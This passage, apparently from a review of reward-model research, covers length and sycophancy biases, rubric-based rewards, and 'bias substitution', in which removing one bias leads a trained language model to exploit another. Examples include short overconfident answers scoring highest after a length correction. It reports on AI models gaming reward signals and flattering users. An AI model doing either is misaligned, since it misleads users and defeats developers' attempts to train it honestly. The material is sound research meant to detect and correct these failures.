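The researchers tested the correction by using five reward models to select the best of 64 answers to each question. On held-out mathematics questions, the average absolute correlation between answer length and score within each question fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, which the researchers considered acceptable because the drop was well within a margin of 5 percentage points.

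The method also reduced penalties for expressing uncertainty and, in some models, preferences for answers in a particular position. It didn't work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it on 24–63% of questions that they otherwise got right. Removing a direction associated with agreement also made the models less likely to agree when the user was right, or had other drawbacks. Removing a direction for sustainability could cause the same problem, because it would remove the theme from every response, even where it is useful.

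Rubric-based rewards restrict what a reward model can learn. Gaebler and colleagues used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty. In their experiments, language models scored responses on 89 of these, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. Developers can inspect and change the weights. In one model, for example, the fitted weight rewarded sycophancy, which the constitution discourages, and the researchers could replace that reward with a penalty.

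The rubric also limited the effect of the gender-biased labels. It had a criterion for treating men and women differently, but none that could directly favour stereotyped recommendations. As the researchers added more bias to the labels, the recommendations of models trained with rubric-based rewards changed little. But developers also can't directly control a behaviour that is missing from the rubric. The experiments selected responses from a fixed set, so they don't show what would happen if a language model could keep searching for ways to score well.

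### Can suppressing one bias strengthen another?

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias from a reward model often doesn't remove the pressure to exploit its other biases. A language model that can no longer raise its score by writing more may do so by sounding more confident. Three of the researchers also worked on *One Bias After Another*, and the new paper examines their own method along with others.

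One experiment demonstrated the problem by training a 3-billion-parameter language model against a public reward model, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. Each penalty was tested in four training runs.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
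| Ability of stated confidence to separate right from wrong answers (AUROC; 0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed at the original model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. It is weaker evidence that the reward model's preference for confidence was responsible, because a model trained to be brief might drop its hedges and explanations even without that preference. Repeating the experiment with the preference removed would help separate the two explanations.

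Scores on a fixed set of test responses can't reliably reveal this problem. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to long careful answers, 1 to short careful ones and 1.5 to short overconfident ones, and a length correction takes 1 point off the long answers. If the test set contains only careful answers, the correction looks perfect, because long and short ones now score the same. But a language model that can write all three types would now score highest with short overconfident answers.

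The outcome of training depends on which answers the language model tends to write. Suppose it starts with 50% long careful answers, 49% short careful ones and 1% overconfident ones, and the penalty for moving away from the original model has a strength of 0.1. In the idealised theory described earlier, training against the uncorrected scores almost eliminates the overconfident answers. After the correction, they score 0.5 points more than all other answers, which multiplies their odds by $e^{5}$, or about 148, and raises their share to 60%. A model that never wrote such answers would be unaffected, although the test scores would be the same.

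Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. They distinguish the possible outcomes by whether true quality rises and whether other undesirable features change:

| True quality after the correction | Other undesirable features stay the same | Other undesirable features change |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
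| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The proof constructs four cases in which the reward model, the correction and all the test data are identical, but training starts from different language models. The outcomes are success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. Any score calculated from the fixed test data is the same in all four cases, even if it uses the true quality of every response. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

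Correcting a reward model for length bias can create a bias towards shorter answers that an average over all prompts hides. One published correction method, applied to five reward models, reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest models then favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the length correlation was stronger than before the correction.

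The researchers found that none of the 30 published works on reducing such biases reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, including mechanistic reward shaping, though that method improved results for four of five reward models. Another 12 reported better quality after training or selection but didn't measure enough of the other undesirable features.

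Developers can address the objection by testing how the corrected reward model affects a language model's responses. They can either train the language model briefly with the reward model, or generate several responses and keep the highest-scoring one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models and measuring correctness as well as length, confidence and sycophancy. The test can show that none of these features got worse, but others might have. It is also useful after relabelling or adding pairs, since these changes also affect which responses score well.

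### Correcting a preference that was right

Longer answers are sometimes better, so a developer who removes every advantage of length can make a reward model worse. *One Bias After Another* tested this with school mathematics questions, comparing wrong answers (184 words on average) with correct ones of about the same length (171 words) and with much longer correct ones (477 words). An older reward model did better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, did worse and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

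The counterfactual pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* caused a similar problem. The original reward models already preferred lists about as often as people did. Fine-tuning them on pairs that penalised lists raised their disagreement with people on this feature from 12.6% to 17.3%. A developer could have avoided this by first comparing the models' preferences with people's, then correcting only the features on which they clearly differed.

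Disagreement on flattery also rose, from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already favoured agreeable responses slightly less often than people did. A developer may want this disagreement if people choose flattering answers out of habit. Human choices are a sensible target for lists if the lists suit the prompts, but for flattery the developer has to decide how far to follow those choices.
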